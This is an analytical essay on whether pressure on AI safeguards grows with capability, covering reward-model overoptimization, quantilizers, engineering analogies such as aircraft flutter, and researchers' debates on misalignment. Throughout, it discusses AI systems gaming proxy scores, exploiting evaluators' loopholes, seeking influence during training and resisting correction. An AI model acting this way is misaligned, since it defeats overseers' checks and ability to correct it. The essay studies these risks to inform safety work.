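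Gao and colleagues' comparison of language models is harder to reconcile with the argument about rising load. They optimized a model with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion against the same proxy. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. So the bigger model didn't put noticeably more load on the proxy. The comparison covers only two sizes, and they did not expect either model to be powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Still, it shows that optimizing a given model further is different from using a more capable one.

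Independent normal errors would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so its fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Random noise in the proxy, which the classification calls regressional, explains why gold scores lag behind proxy scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, in which optimization reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. (The remaining types are causal, where the proxy rewards something that only accompanies quality, and adversarial, where the system manipulates the proxy.) Kwa and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that the errors were probably not independent of true value, because the features that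 inflated the proxy score also made the answers worse.

The experiment's gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the curves don't measure any harm from the difference between the gold model and what people want.

### Feedback, search and capability since 2022

Later papers describe the same general rise and fall but agree much less on where the peak lies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the useful limit of best-of-$n$ sampling at roughly 64 to 256 answers, after which the reward model's errors dominate. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a broad class of such methods inevitably improves results at first and then worsens them. Such a finding must rest on assumptions about the errors, because independent normal errors never produce a decline.

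Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers can safely optimize for a given amount of feedback. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The limit arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. A system can't expect to do better than picking the best of those $2M$ answers, however well it uses the data. If the true rewards are independent and normal, the best of $2M$ is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Beyond that point, a larger KL budget lets the model move further from its starting point without any more information about which answers are better.

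Since the KL of best-of-$n$ sampling is about $\log n$, if $K$ grows in step with $\log M$, then $n$ grows in step with $M$. Choosing among ten times as many answers then takes about ten times as much feedback. This is the same requirement as for the simple check, whose error rate had to fall as fast as the number of tries rose. This estimate may be optimistic, because the procedure Aouad and colleagues construct to achieve the gain compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. With that procedure, ten times as many answers would take a hundred times the feedback.

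They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy and noise-free comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the comparisons were noisy. The data therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic returns to feedback better than the exact square root. Raising $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, increased $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

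*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The paper compares two robots that are ignorant in different ways. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen score over camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would probably be terrible. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between these two cases.

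They then give conditions under which a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence and doesn't require hostility. But the result is for an agent that maximizes the proxy perfectly, which is a strong assumption. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

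### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

One way to limit the search is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The designers begin with a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. The system ranks these by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best one. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the top 10%.

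The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off have $Q(a)=0$. The actions above it had a total probability of $q$, which now has to add up to 1, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. No action can therefore exceed

$$Q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which may be zero but not negative, and which the score may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

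$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

If people's actions cause £1 of damage on average, the actions of a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ cause at most £10 on average. The worst case occurs when every harmful action is in the top 10%. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

A quantilizer limits the same risk as in the first example. If bad plans that fool the check have a total probability $e$ under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer picks one with probability at most $e/q$. With $e$ at one in a million and $q$ at one in a thousand, the risk is at most 0.1%. For best-of-$n$ sampling from the same distribution, the limit is $ne$, so a quantilizer with $q=1/n$ has the same limit as a search through $n$ plans. But the designers fix $q$, so even if a later version becomes much better at working out which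 actions score well, the limit stays the same as long as $q$ and the trusted distribution don't change.

A quantilizer also prevents the failure that the KL penalty allowed. KL is an average, so a model can make one very rare answer enormously more likely while its KL stays small. A quantilizer limits the increase for each answer separately. With $q=0.1$, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion answer to at most one in 100 billion, whereas the model in the earlier example raised it to one in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL is nevertheless much larger, at 2.3 nats compared with 0.00015 for that model.

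The price is performance. In the model with independent normal errors, the figures are:

| Fraction sampled | Limit on expected harm, relative to the trusted distribution | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All (imitation) | 1 times | 0 |
| Top 10% | 10 times | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 2.4 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds about 0.6 to the average true value and raises the limit on harm tenfold. The more serious drawback is that a quantilizer can't do much that its trusted distribution hardly ever does. If one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about one in a trillion to choose it reliably, and the guarantee would then be worthless.

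In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) finds that quantilization gives the best available guarantee when the proxy can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If the limit applies to overrating instead, either plain imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

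Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish quickly. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third let a pinball player collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better on the true aim than the optimizers in all three. They clearly beat imitation only for the hopping robot, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the experiments don't follow it very closely.

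MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the limits on individual decisions multiply. A system that makes ten decisions in a row, each from its top 10%, can make a particular sequence of decisions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. That limit offers little protection if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. The designers could avoid this by having the system pick whole plans instead of single steps, but then they would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

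Developers also need a source for the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. For instance, a language model might write 1,000 answers, and a program might pick one at random from the best 100. The guarantee then depends on the model that wrote the answers. Replacing that model with a more capable one changes the trusted distribution, and a limit of ten times the new distribution's expected harm is reassuring only if developers know that the new model's answers are safe.

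### Guided search and better proposals

All these calculations treat plans as independent draws, but a real system's plans aren't independent. If a system produces a thousand slight variations on one plan, a check that rejects the first will probably reject the rest for the same reason. The thousand plans may then amount to only one test of the check, in which case the formula overstates the risk.

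A system that learns from its failures can be far more dangerous than the formula suggests. For example, suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and only one setting opens it. There are about a million settings, so guessing at random will typically take hundreds of thousands of tries. If the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, 20 tries are enough. Developers who measured the error rate with random guesses would have set the capacity at about 10,000 tries for a 1% risk, which is far more than a search that uses the clicks would need.

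KL has the same weakness when used to measure search. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while increasing KL only slightly, and that other changes increase KL without affecting either score. They advise against using KL to compare different methods of optimization.

Greater capability can also reduce the load by improving the plans a system proposes. If a new version considers ten times as many plans but the share of bad plans falls to a tenth of what it was, the check faces the same number of bad plans as before. The risk may still rise if the new version also learns from rejections. It is also unclear whether a well-motivated system would search for plans that fool its own evaluator, and how often current models exploit flawed tests has to be measured. The formulas take the number of bad plans and the error rate as given, but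 a more capable system may change both.

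## Do ordinary machines face loads that grow with their own performance?

Many machines face loads that grow, unlike the steady traffic on a bridge. A faster aeroplane meets stronger forces from the air, a nuclear chain reaction feeds itself, and the computers used to attack a cipher get better every year. These examples make it harder to defend Pace's claim that alignment differs in kind from every other field of engineering.

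### Aircraft flutter

The force of the air on a moving body is proportional to the square of its speed, as NASA's *Velocity Effects* derives from Newton's second law. A body that moves twice as fast meets twice as much air each second and changes that air's speed by twice as much, so the force quadruples. A more powerful engine can therefore use up the safety margin of an unchanged wing. A wing with a safety factor of 1.5 would lose its whole margin at $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$ times the original speed if it kept the same angle in air of the same density. In steady flight the pilot lowers the angle as the speed rises, so the full increase appears only in sharp manoeuvres.

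Flutter is a more dangerous effect of speed. A wing can bend up and down and can also twist, as Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* explains, and each motion has its own natural frequency. Twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the resulting change in lift bends the wing. Above a certain speed, the two motions can synchronize so that the air pushes the wing up while it is rising and down while it is falling. Each cycle then adds energy, as a well-timed push does to a child on a swing. At lower speeds, friction and the air remove more energy than the motion gains, so the vibration dies away.

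Extra strength hardly helps once flutter has begun. Suppose the wing vibrates five times a second and each swing is 5% larger than the last. The swings double in size in about 14 cycles, or three seconds. A wing that could bend 1.5 times as far before breaking would last only about eight cycles longer, or less than two seconds.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeroelastic stability requirements* therefore set the margin in speed. In normal conditions, a large aeroplane must be free from flutter up to 15% above its design dive speed, the top speed its designers provide for, with an allowance for aeroplanes that stay below the speed of sound. A 15% margin in speed is a 32% margin in force. US rules of the mid-1940s required a 20% margin in speed, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024). Garcia's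 *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (2026) notes that Europe reduced its margin from 20% to 15% for large aeroplanes in 2005 and still uses 20% for small ones.

This margin is measured from the design dive speed. If that speed is 400 knots, the manufacturer has to show that the aeroplane is free from flutter up to 460. If the manufacturer later raises the dive speed to 440, it has to show this up to 506 knots, and the old evidence covers a margin of under 5%. Garcia, a structures expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists an increase in dive speed among the changes that typically require a new flutter assessment. A coat of paint on a control surface can also require one, because it adds weight. The US rules also require new full-scale flight tests after a modification, unless the manufacturer shows that it has an insignificant effect on stability.

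These rules followed a long series of accidents and surprises. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case of flutter to a British bomber in 1916, whose two elevators moved independently until engineers joined them with a tube. After the First World War, higher speeds and wings without external bracing brought more wing flutter, and racing pilots encountered it repeatedly while trying to break speed records. Flight near the speed of sound then brought "buzz", a rapid vibration of the control surfaces, with 21 cases between 1947 and 1956. Supersonic flight brought flutter of the skin panels, which destroyed one fighter aircraft in the 1950s. Better performance therefore increased the known load and also exposed aircraft to kinds of flutter that had never occurred in slower ones.

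Engineers can calculate much of this in advance, but they also test it. They shake the aeroplane on the ground to check their model, then fly it at gradually higher speeds while measuring how quickly vibrations die away. Kehoe still calls these flights hazardous, because measurements at lower speeds don't reliably predict stability at higher ones, and an aeroplane can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. A weak test can also miss flutter. In one flight test in the 1950s, pilots shook a tail fin with sharp movements of the rudder and saw no flutter, but small rockets on the same structure set it off at a speed 5 knots lower.

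Manufacturers occasionally leave a load of this kind in place and control it. Boeing's 747-8F freighter had a vibration that started by itself, grew to a certain size, and didn't completely die away. Boeing proposed to reduce it by moving the outboard ailerons automatically. Existing rules didn't cover such a system, so the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2011) proposed new ones, which require the vibration to remain stable and harmless even when the system is off.

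Stiffening one part of an aeroplane can change how a distant part vibrates, so reinforcing the structure may move the weak point. But nothing is searching for the weak point. The aeroplane has a limited number of important ways to vibrate, and engineers can recalculate them after each change.

A bridge's own movement can add to the load on it. *Wind Tunnel Measurements for Flutter of a Long-Afterbody Bridge Deck* (Chen, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes flutter as a self-excited vibration that can make a bridge collapse. However, carrying more traffic doesn't make the wind stronger.

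### Nuclear reactors

In a reactor, a uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1.

How fast the chain reaction grows depends on a small group of late neutrons. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, emerge almost at once, but with uranium-235 about 0.65% emerge seconds to a minute later, from the decaying fragments of the split nuclei. As long as $k$ is less than about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so their delay limits its speed. Above that, the prompt neutrons alone are enough to make it grow. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this narrow gap between $k =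 1$ and about 1.0065.

In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the pile, the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of Chicago. It consisted of 45,000 graphite blocks with uranium among them. It had no concrete containment, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. On 2 December, Fermi predicted that pulling this rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off, and he ordered it done. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and then Fermi shut the pile down. Those 14 doublings amount to a factor of $2^{14}=16{,}384$, which agrees with the 16,000-fold rise that Yudkowsky and Soares report.

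He had raised $k$ to only 1.0006. The reaction took two minutes to double at that value because some of the neutrons arrived late. If all of them had been prompt, and each generation had taken a thousandth of a second, it would have doubled in a little over a second. At a $k$ of 1.02, with 0.65% of the neutrons arriving late, the prompt neutrons alone would multiply the reaction by roughly 600,000 in one second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

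What happens when a reactor goes 0.65% too far depends on its design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it explodes, but they also mention that a builder can arrange the materials so that the reaction slows down when the reactor overheats. In other designs, including the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, boiling cooling water increases $k$, so a rise in power can cause a further rise.

The 0.65% gap is also a poor example of a margin that shrinks as a machine improves, because a reactor running steadily has a $k$ of exactly 1 whether it produces one watt or a billion. A more powerful reactor produces more heat and radiation, which makes a loss of cooling more dangerous. The story does show the importance of knowing where the limit is. Someone who had learned only from smaller piles, where the reaction always settled down by itself, would have had no warning that a few more bricks would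 let it keep growing.

The pile had few of the usual precautions, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute its safety to Fermi's understanding. They admit that he could have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb also had a theory, but they wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert, and the explosion was, by this account, three times as powerful as they expected. There isn't yet a comparable theory for AI. Steven Adler makes the same contrast in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he says that nuclear scientists know the multiplication factor at which a reaction runs away, but nobody knows exactly at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous.

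### Ciphers

The load on a cipher comes from people who want to read the messages, and their simplest method is to try every key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key, so there were $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. That same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing around $20 million could find a key within about a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. This was possible because computing had become much cheaper, not because DES had become weaker.

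This kind of growth is fairly easy to plan for. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so if attackers' computing power doubles every two years, they can search keys one bit longer every two years. The standard that replaced DES in 2001 has keys of at least 128 bits. At that rate, the extra 72 bits would last 144 years, and the longer keys add very little work for legitimate users.

But attackers don't have to try every key. An obvious repair for DES is to encrypt each message twice with two different keys, which seems to give 112 bits. Suppose an attacker has one message in both its original and its encrypted form. She encrypts the original with every possible first key and stores the results. Then she decrypts the encrypted version with every possible second key and looks for a match with the stored results. This takes about $2\times2^{56}=2^{57}$ operations, instead of the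 $2^{112}$ needed to try every pair of keys, although it needs an enormous amount of storage. Measured in operations, the second key adds one bit instead of 56.

Designers can calculate how much computation it takes to try every key, but not how much an attack that nobody has invented would take. If the cipher is strong enough, attackers can instead steal the key or trick someone into revealing it. This pressure all comes from outside the cipher. A faster cipher doesn't give its attackers faster computers, though a widely used one is more worth attacking.

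### Which part of the AI case is unusual

| Case | Source of the load | Does it grow with the design's own performance? | Does it respond to the safeguard? | Can designers calculate it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flutter | The aeroplane's motion through the air | Yes, with speed | No, though a repair can move the weak point | Largely, with flight tests as a check |
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction in the fuel | Partly: heat and radiation rise with power, but the 0.65% gap doesn't shrink | No | Yes, if the physics is complete |
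| Cipher | Attackers outside | No | Yes | For trying every key, but not for new methods |
| AI system, if the argument is right | The system's own search | Yes | It can | Not at present |

Ordinary machines also face loads that grow with their own performance. Aircraft designers have worked with such loads for a century, and they handle them by specifying a safety margin for a stated speed and demonstrating it again when that speed increases. Loads that adapt also exist outside AI, and cipher designers assume from the start that attackers will adapt.

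AI systems are unusual because a load that can adapt to the safeguard comes from inside the product. When an engineer stiffens a wing, the same equations still describe the airflow, so she can predict what will happen next. A cipher designer cannot predict attackers this way, but he can improve the cipher without making them more capable. If an AI system's useful work and its pressure on a safeguard come from the same search, its developers cannot reliably predict that pressure, and they cannot improve the search without also strengthening the pressure.

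People have dealt with this combination before, though in institutions rather than machines. If a company pays its sales staff for each contract, its most resourceful employees may sell the most and also be the best at writing contracts that earn them a bonus but lose the company money. When the company changes the bonus, they study the new rules just as carefully. Companies survive this, mostly by revising the rules and watching for odd results, but managers don't claim to have calculated a safety factor. Pace's "difference in kind" is therefore more convincing when AI is compared with aeroplanes and reactors than when it is compared with everything people have had to manage.

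### Achiam and Byrnes on standard safety practice

If engineers already manage growing loads, AI developers could perhaps borrow their methods. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough, and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022, he called for a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out particular behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

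In his reply, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes described how some of his former colleagues built instruments for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't rehearse the flight, but the instruments worked the first time. The engineers knew exactly what the instruments had to do and in what conditions, and they had a detailed model of how the instruments worked. They tested them for heat, vibration and radiation and compared the measurements with the model's predictions, so a mismatch could reveal something the model had left out.

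Byrnes doubts that anyone can yet do this for AGI. His main example is an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. A system like that would be valuable because it could do things its owners hadn't thought of, so they couldn't specify in advance what it should do.

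One answer is to specify only what the system must *not* do. A commenter on the essay recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, a specialist in industrial accidents, which start from unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, its designers plan to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, and they needn't describe everything else it does. Byrnes considers a similar proposal, a list of prohibitions such as obeying the law. He argues that if the system follows the list only literally, a smart AGI will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the list's intent, the list could be just "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to guarantee obedience to that either.

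He also objects that the conditions in use will differ from those in any safe test, so developers can't safely find out what millions of very capable systems will do in the world by watching a few in a closed environment. Another commenter suggests aiming instead for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this with a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. That is better than nothing, but it is little evidence of how the car will perform at high speed in cold rain.

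The missing specification and the untested conditions can be problems even when load doesn't grow. An AI running a company would lack a specification even if it never improved, and a bridge in an unfamiliar climate could face untested conditions even if its traffic stayed the same. Conversely, an aeroplane has a very clear specification, but flying faster still brings it closer to flutter. Only Byrnes's point about loopholes is close to the claim that load rises with capability, and he asserts it without measuring how much further a more capable system would search. His other objections, if correct, show that standard engineering would be hard to apply to AGI, not that load rises with capability.

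Byrnes and Achiam also disagree less than Achiam's remark suggests. Byrnes calls the standard practices the bare minimum for making a new system work the first time in a new situation, and he hopes AI developers will eventually apply them, perhaps by specifying a system's motives instead of its actions. But he says nobody knows how to do this, and AI companies mostly lack the culture and time for it. A commenter who agrees with Byrnes about AGI points out that developers already write long specifications for chatbots and extend them as the models improve, which is some evidence for Achiam's view, at least for current systems.

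Byrnes also considers the objection that such rigorous methods would be unnecessary if capability rose gradually, because developers could test each small step and correct what goes wrong. He replies that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing it at a tenth and then two tenths of its power doesn't make the full test safe. Flutter engineers do work in small steps, which Garcia puts at 5 to 10 kilometres an hour near the top speed. They can do this because vibrations usually take longer to die away as the aircraft gets closer to flutter, so engineers can measure the danger before the wing breaks. They have also learned from failures, such as the Junkers airliner that fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. Small steps would help AI developers in the same way if they had a similar warning sign and could survive occasional failures.

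## Does the pressure exist only if the system is already misaligned?

Many researchers accept that a hostile AI system would put growing pressure on its safeguards, but see no reason why anyone would end up with one. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* recalls a debate in which Francesca Rossi of IBM agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee-fetching machine that didn't share people's values, but asked why anyone would do that. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that developers would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. If they are right, the load rises with capability only in systems that are already misaligned, and developers could make an aligned system more capable without worrying about its safeguards.

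### Training does not think back

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, gives a detailed version of this reply. He points out that in computer security, a filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Nothing adapts like this when developers train a model. If a training method produces a model with decent values 99% of the time, the training algorithm won't change itself to make the method less effective. Pope says the laws governing training aren't "thinking back" at the developers, but a misaligned AI would be, and he agrees that its developers would then need the habits of a security engineer.

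The attacks on models in use come from users. Some users write prompts to make ChatGPT break its rules, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Pope thinks this matters more than whether a successful prompt exists, because nobody expects people to withstand every kind of pressure either. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make almost anybody act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. A system that can identify its weak points and avoids them needs much less protection than one that seeks them out.

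He also doubts that training a model to get a high score gives it the goal of getting a high score. Water runs downhill reliably, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to sink further. Similarly, a language model predicts text well without trying to make the world's text easier to predict. If that is generally true, the search for high scores may largely end when training does.

Pope's figure of 99% is more reassuring for one model than for a whole industry. If developers trained 70 models and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, there would be about an even chance that at least one did. Pope suggests ways of improving on 99%, such as training several models and having them check one another. That would work well if the models failed independently, but models that share a training method and most of their data might also share a fault, even if no model were trying to fool the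 check.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, makes a related point in the comments under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Suppose developers have a detector meant to catch a system turning hostile while they can still stop it. As long as the system is friendly, nothing is working against the detector. It still has to be extremely reliable, because a chance miss could leave the developers with a system that, unlike a bad weld, resists correction. Shah concludes that they need very low failure rates even though there is no adversary.

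He lists several ways in which a powerful adversary might never arise:

- Developers might agree not to build the most dangerous systems.
- Very capable systems might turn out not to have definite goals.
- People might become more capable along with their AI systems, as they did with the internet, so that no system ever gets far ahead of them.
- Developers might align a system slightly smarter than people, use it to design the next one, and continue in the same way.

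All of this assumes that capability rises gradually. Shah says that a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic.

### Loopholes without hostility

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, replied to Shah that the problem starts before any hostility. He quoted a passage in which Soares imagines a program with a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. If each flaw showed up independently in 1% of uses, all twelve would occur together by chance about once in $10^{24}$ uses, but an attacker who knew about them could trigger them all at once. Soares thinks an AI system's search for high scores can have a similar effect without the system acting as an adversary, because scores are often highest in extreme situations. Bensinger added that Garrabrant thinks his own essay on how optimization amplifies small errors expresses the same idea.

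On Bensinger's account, the strange and extreme search comes before any hostility, which is a likely result of handling the search badly. If so, developers have to achieve Shah's low failure rate while the search is already straining their objective and training method.

Shah found this helpful and gave several reasons why such a search needn't end in disaster. He expects developers to learn what to look for from some failures that do only limited damage. He also expects that a system with a simple fixed goal and no common sense would be useless long before it matched human intelligence, so capable systems will have to understand what people take for granted. Such a system may be unsure exactly what people want, in which case it would usually avoid extreme actions, because they tend to be good for only a few of the possible goals.

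Pope gives evidence that pre-training supplies some of this common sense. Suppose developers want a model to pick out sentences about the past, and every such sentence in their examples happens to contain the word "the". Both rules fit the examples. A model with little experience of language may learn to look for "the", while one that has processed a great deal of text is more likely to learn about tense. Pope cites research on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in which more pre-training moved the model from such shortcuts towards proper linguistic rules. Here, greater capability reduces the load. But a sensible guess was enough in this case because both rules fit the examples. In the list-sorting test with one wrong answer in its key, the score rewards the wrong behaviour, and a model needs more than good guesses to resist it.

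Pope's critic in the debate accepted that training isn't hostile but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Developers choose the score and the examples, and a poor choice can produce a program that does reason against them. The critic believed that most choices would fail to produce an aligned system, so developers need a security engineer's caution. Pope thinks an aligned system is much easier to produce. Neither had measured what share of choices would produce one.

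Another argument for a rising load doesn't depend on what the system's goals are. Every safeguard rests on assumptions, and people are in danger only if some of them are false. An AI system's main job is to learn what is true, so a more capable system will be better at finding out which assumptions are false. For example, developers might delete every document about a certain poison from the training data but keep all the related chemistry. A capable enough model could work out the recipe from what remains. The developers would then wish their model were less capable, and according to this argument, that wish already puts them in an adversarial position.

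The poison example is convincing because that safeguard relied on the model's ignorance, which most safeguards don't. Someone who lives in a house for years learns which window doesn't lock, but this makes a burglary more likely only if they want to rob the house or tell someone who does. Similarly, a more capable model is more likely to notice a broken test, but whether it exploits, ignores or reports the flaw depends on its aims and habits.

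### Caring about the goal or about its evaluation

In 2022, Alex Turner gave a reason why a capable system might not look for loopholes at all. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well, and who can choose what he will care about. If she makes him care about how she would rate his plans, he does well at first. As he gets smarter, he realizes that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that puts him near the gym, so he does less homework and hangs around there. A superintelligent son would look for whatever argument or trick produced the highest rating. But if she makes him care about working hard, he has no use for such a trick, because it wouldn't get any work done.

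Half of Turner's argument supports the claim that load rises with capability. He thinks that if developers build a system to find the plans that an evaluator rates highest, it will exploit the evaluator once it is capable enough. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of comparable intelligence. Making the evaluator smarter along with the planner doesn't reassure him, because the planner also gets better at understanding how the evaluator works. He recommends avoiding this design. A system that cares about the goal itself will still sometimes overrate a plan, but it may consider only a handful of plans, and it has a reason to avoid such errors instead of seeking them out.

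Shah replied that the mother still has to get her son to care about the right thing, and he might end up caring about something slightly different. A son who cares about doing *challenging* work might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah made the same point about Turner's main example, an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. During training, the developers might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, or reward the system for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks. The finished system might then cover the universe with clear quartz. It would have succeeded by its own standards without fooling any evaluator.

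Turner and Shah disagree about how much such errors matter. Turner says that values needn't be perfect. He would expect his life to turn out much the same even if a strange impulse took over his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code. Shah thinks it depends on the error, and that even a system that really cares about diamonds will put pressure on its own idea of a diamond. Suppose it runs a huge number of diamond factories and could save energy by allowing some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and it gains a lot by setting a loose limit. Turner answers that this system would want to set the limit correctly, while a system that cares only about ratings would be happy to find a mistake in them.

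That difference makes Turner's kind of system safer to run, but it shifts much of the load to training. An evaluator no longer has to withstand the finished system's search, but the training method has to instil the right value. If the training works, this may be a good trade, because developers can supervise training and the algorithm doesn't reason about how to resist them.

### How would developers know that a system is aligned?

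Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, compared a hostile AI with badly insecure software. He said that if he had written some code and it was now searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something would have gone extremely wrong in a way that "feels preventable." Hostility may be the default, as insecurity is in software, and still result from an avoidable mistake. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano shouldn't call this failure extreme and somewhat strange when nobody knows how to avoid it. Another participant pointed out that most possible bridge designs would also fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody could yet sketch the equivalent for AI.

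Christiano's own estimate lends some support to Yudkowsky's point. He gave a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method for which he and others couldn't think of a plausible route to such a disaster. He thought the mistake was avoidable in principle but didn't claim that anyone already knew how to avoid it.

They agree on the goal. Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that no part of a design should pit the AI's wits against its designers'. He compares a design that breaks this rule to a toaster with one element to heat the toast and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down. His Omni Test for a design is whether the AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would, only its lack of knowledge and power is holding it back. Yudkowsky considers that a bug, like a flaw that would crash a space probe whenever all the other planets lined up, however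 rarely that happens.

The Omni Test shows that the reply works only with a demanding definition of "aligned". The load on a system's safeguards stays low as its capability rises only if the system's good behaviour never depended on its limits. Pope would probably call this standard too strict, since people don't meet it either. Nobody can run the test, so developers have to rely on training and ordinary tests, both of which can fail.

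*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a passage by Christiano describing how training might produce a hostile system even though nobody wanted one. Training tries out an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such policies, compared with policies that just pursue the intended goal.

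What developers can conclude from a passed test depends heavily on that frequency. Suppose that aligned systems always pass.

| Share of trained systems that are misaligned | Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance that a system that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% |

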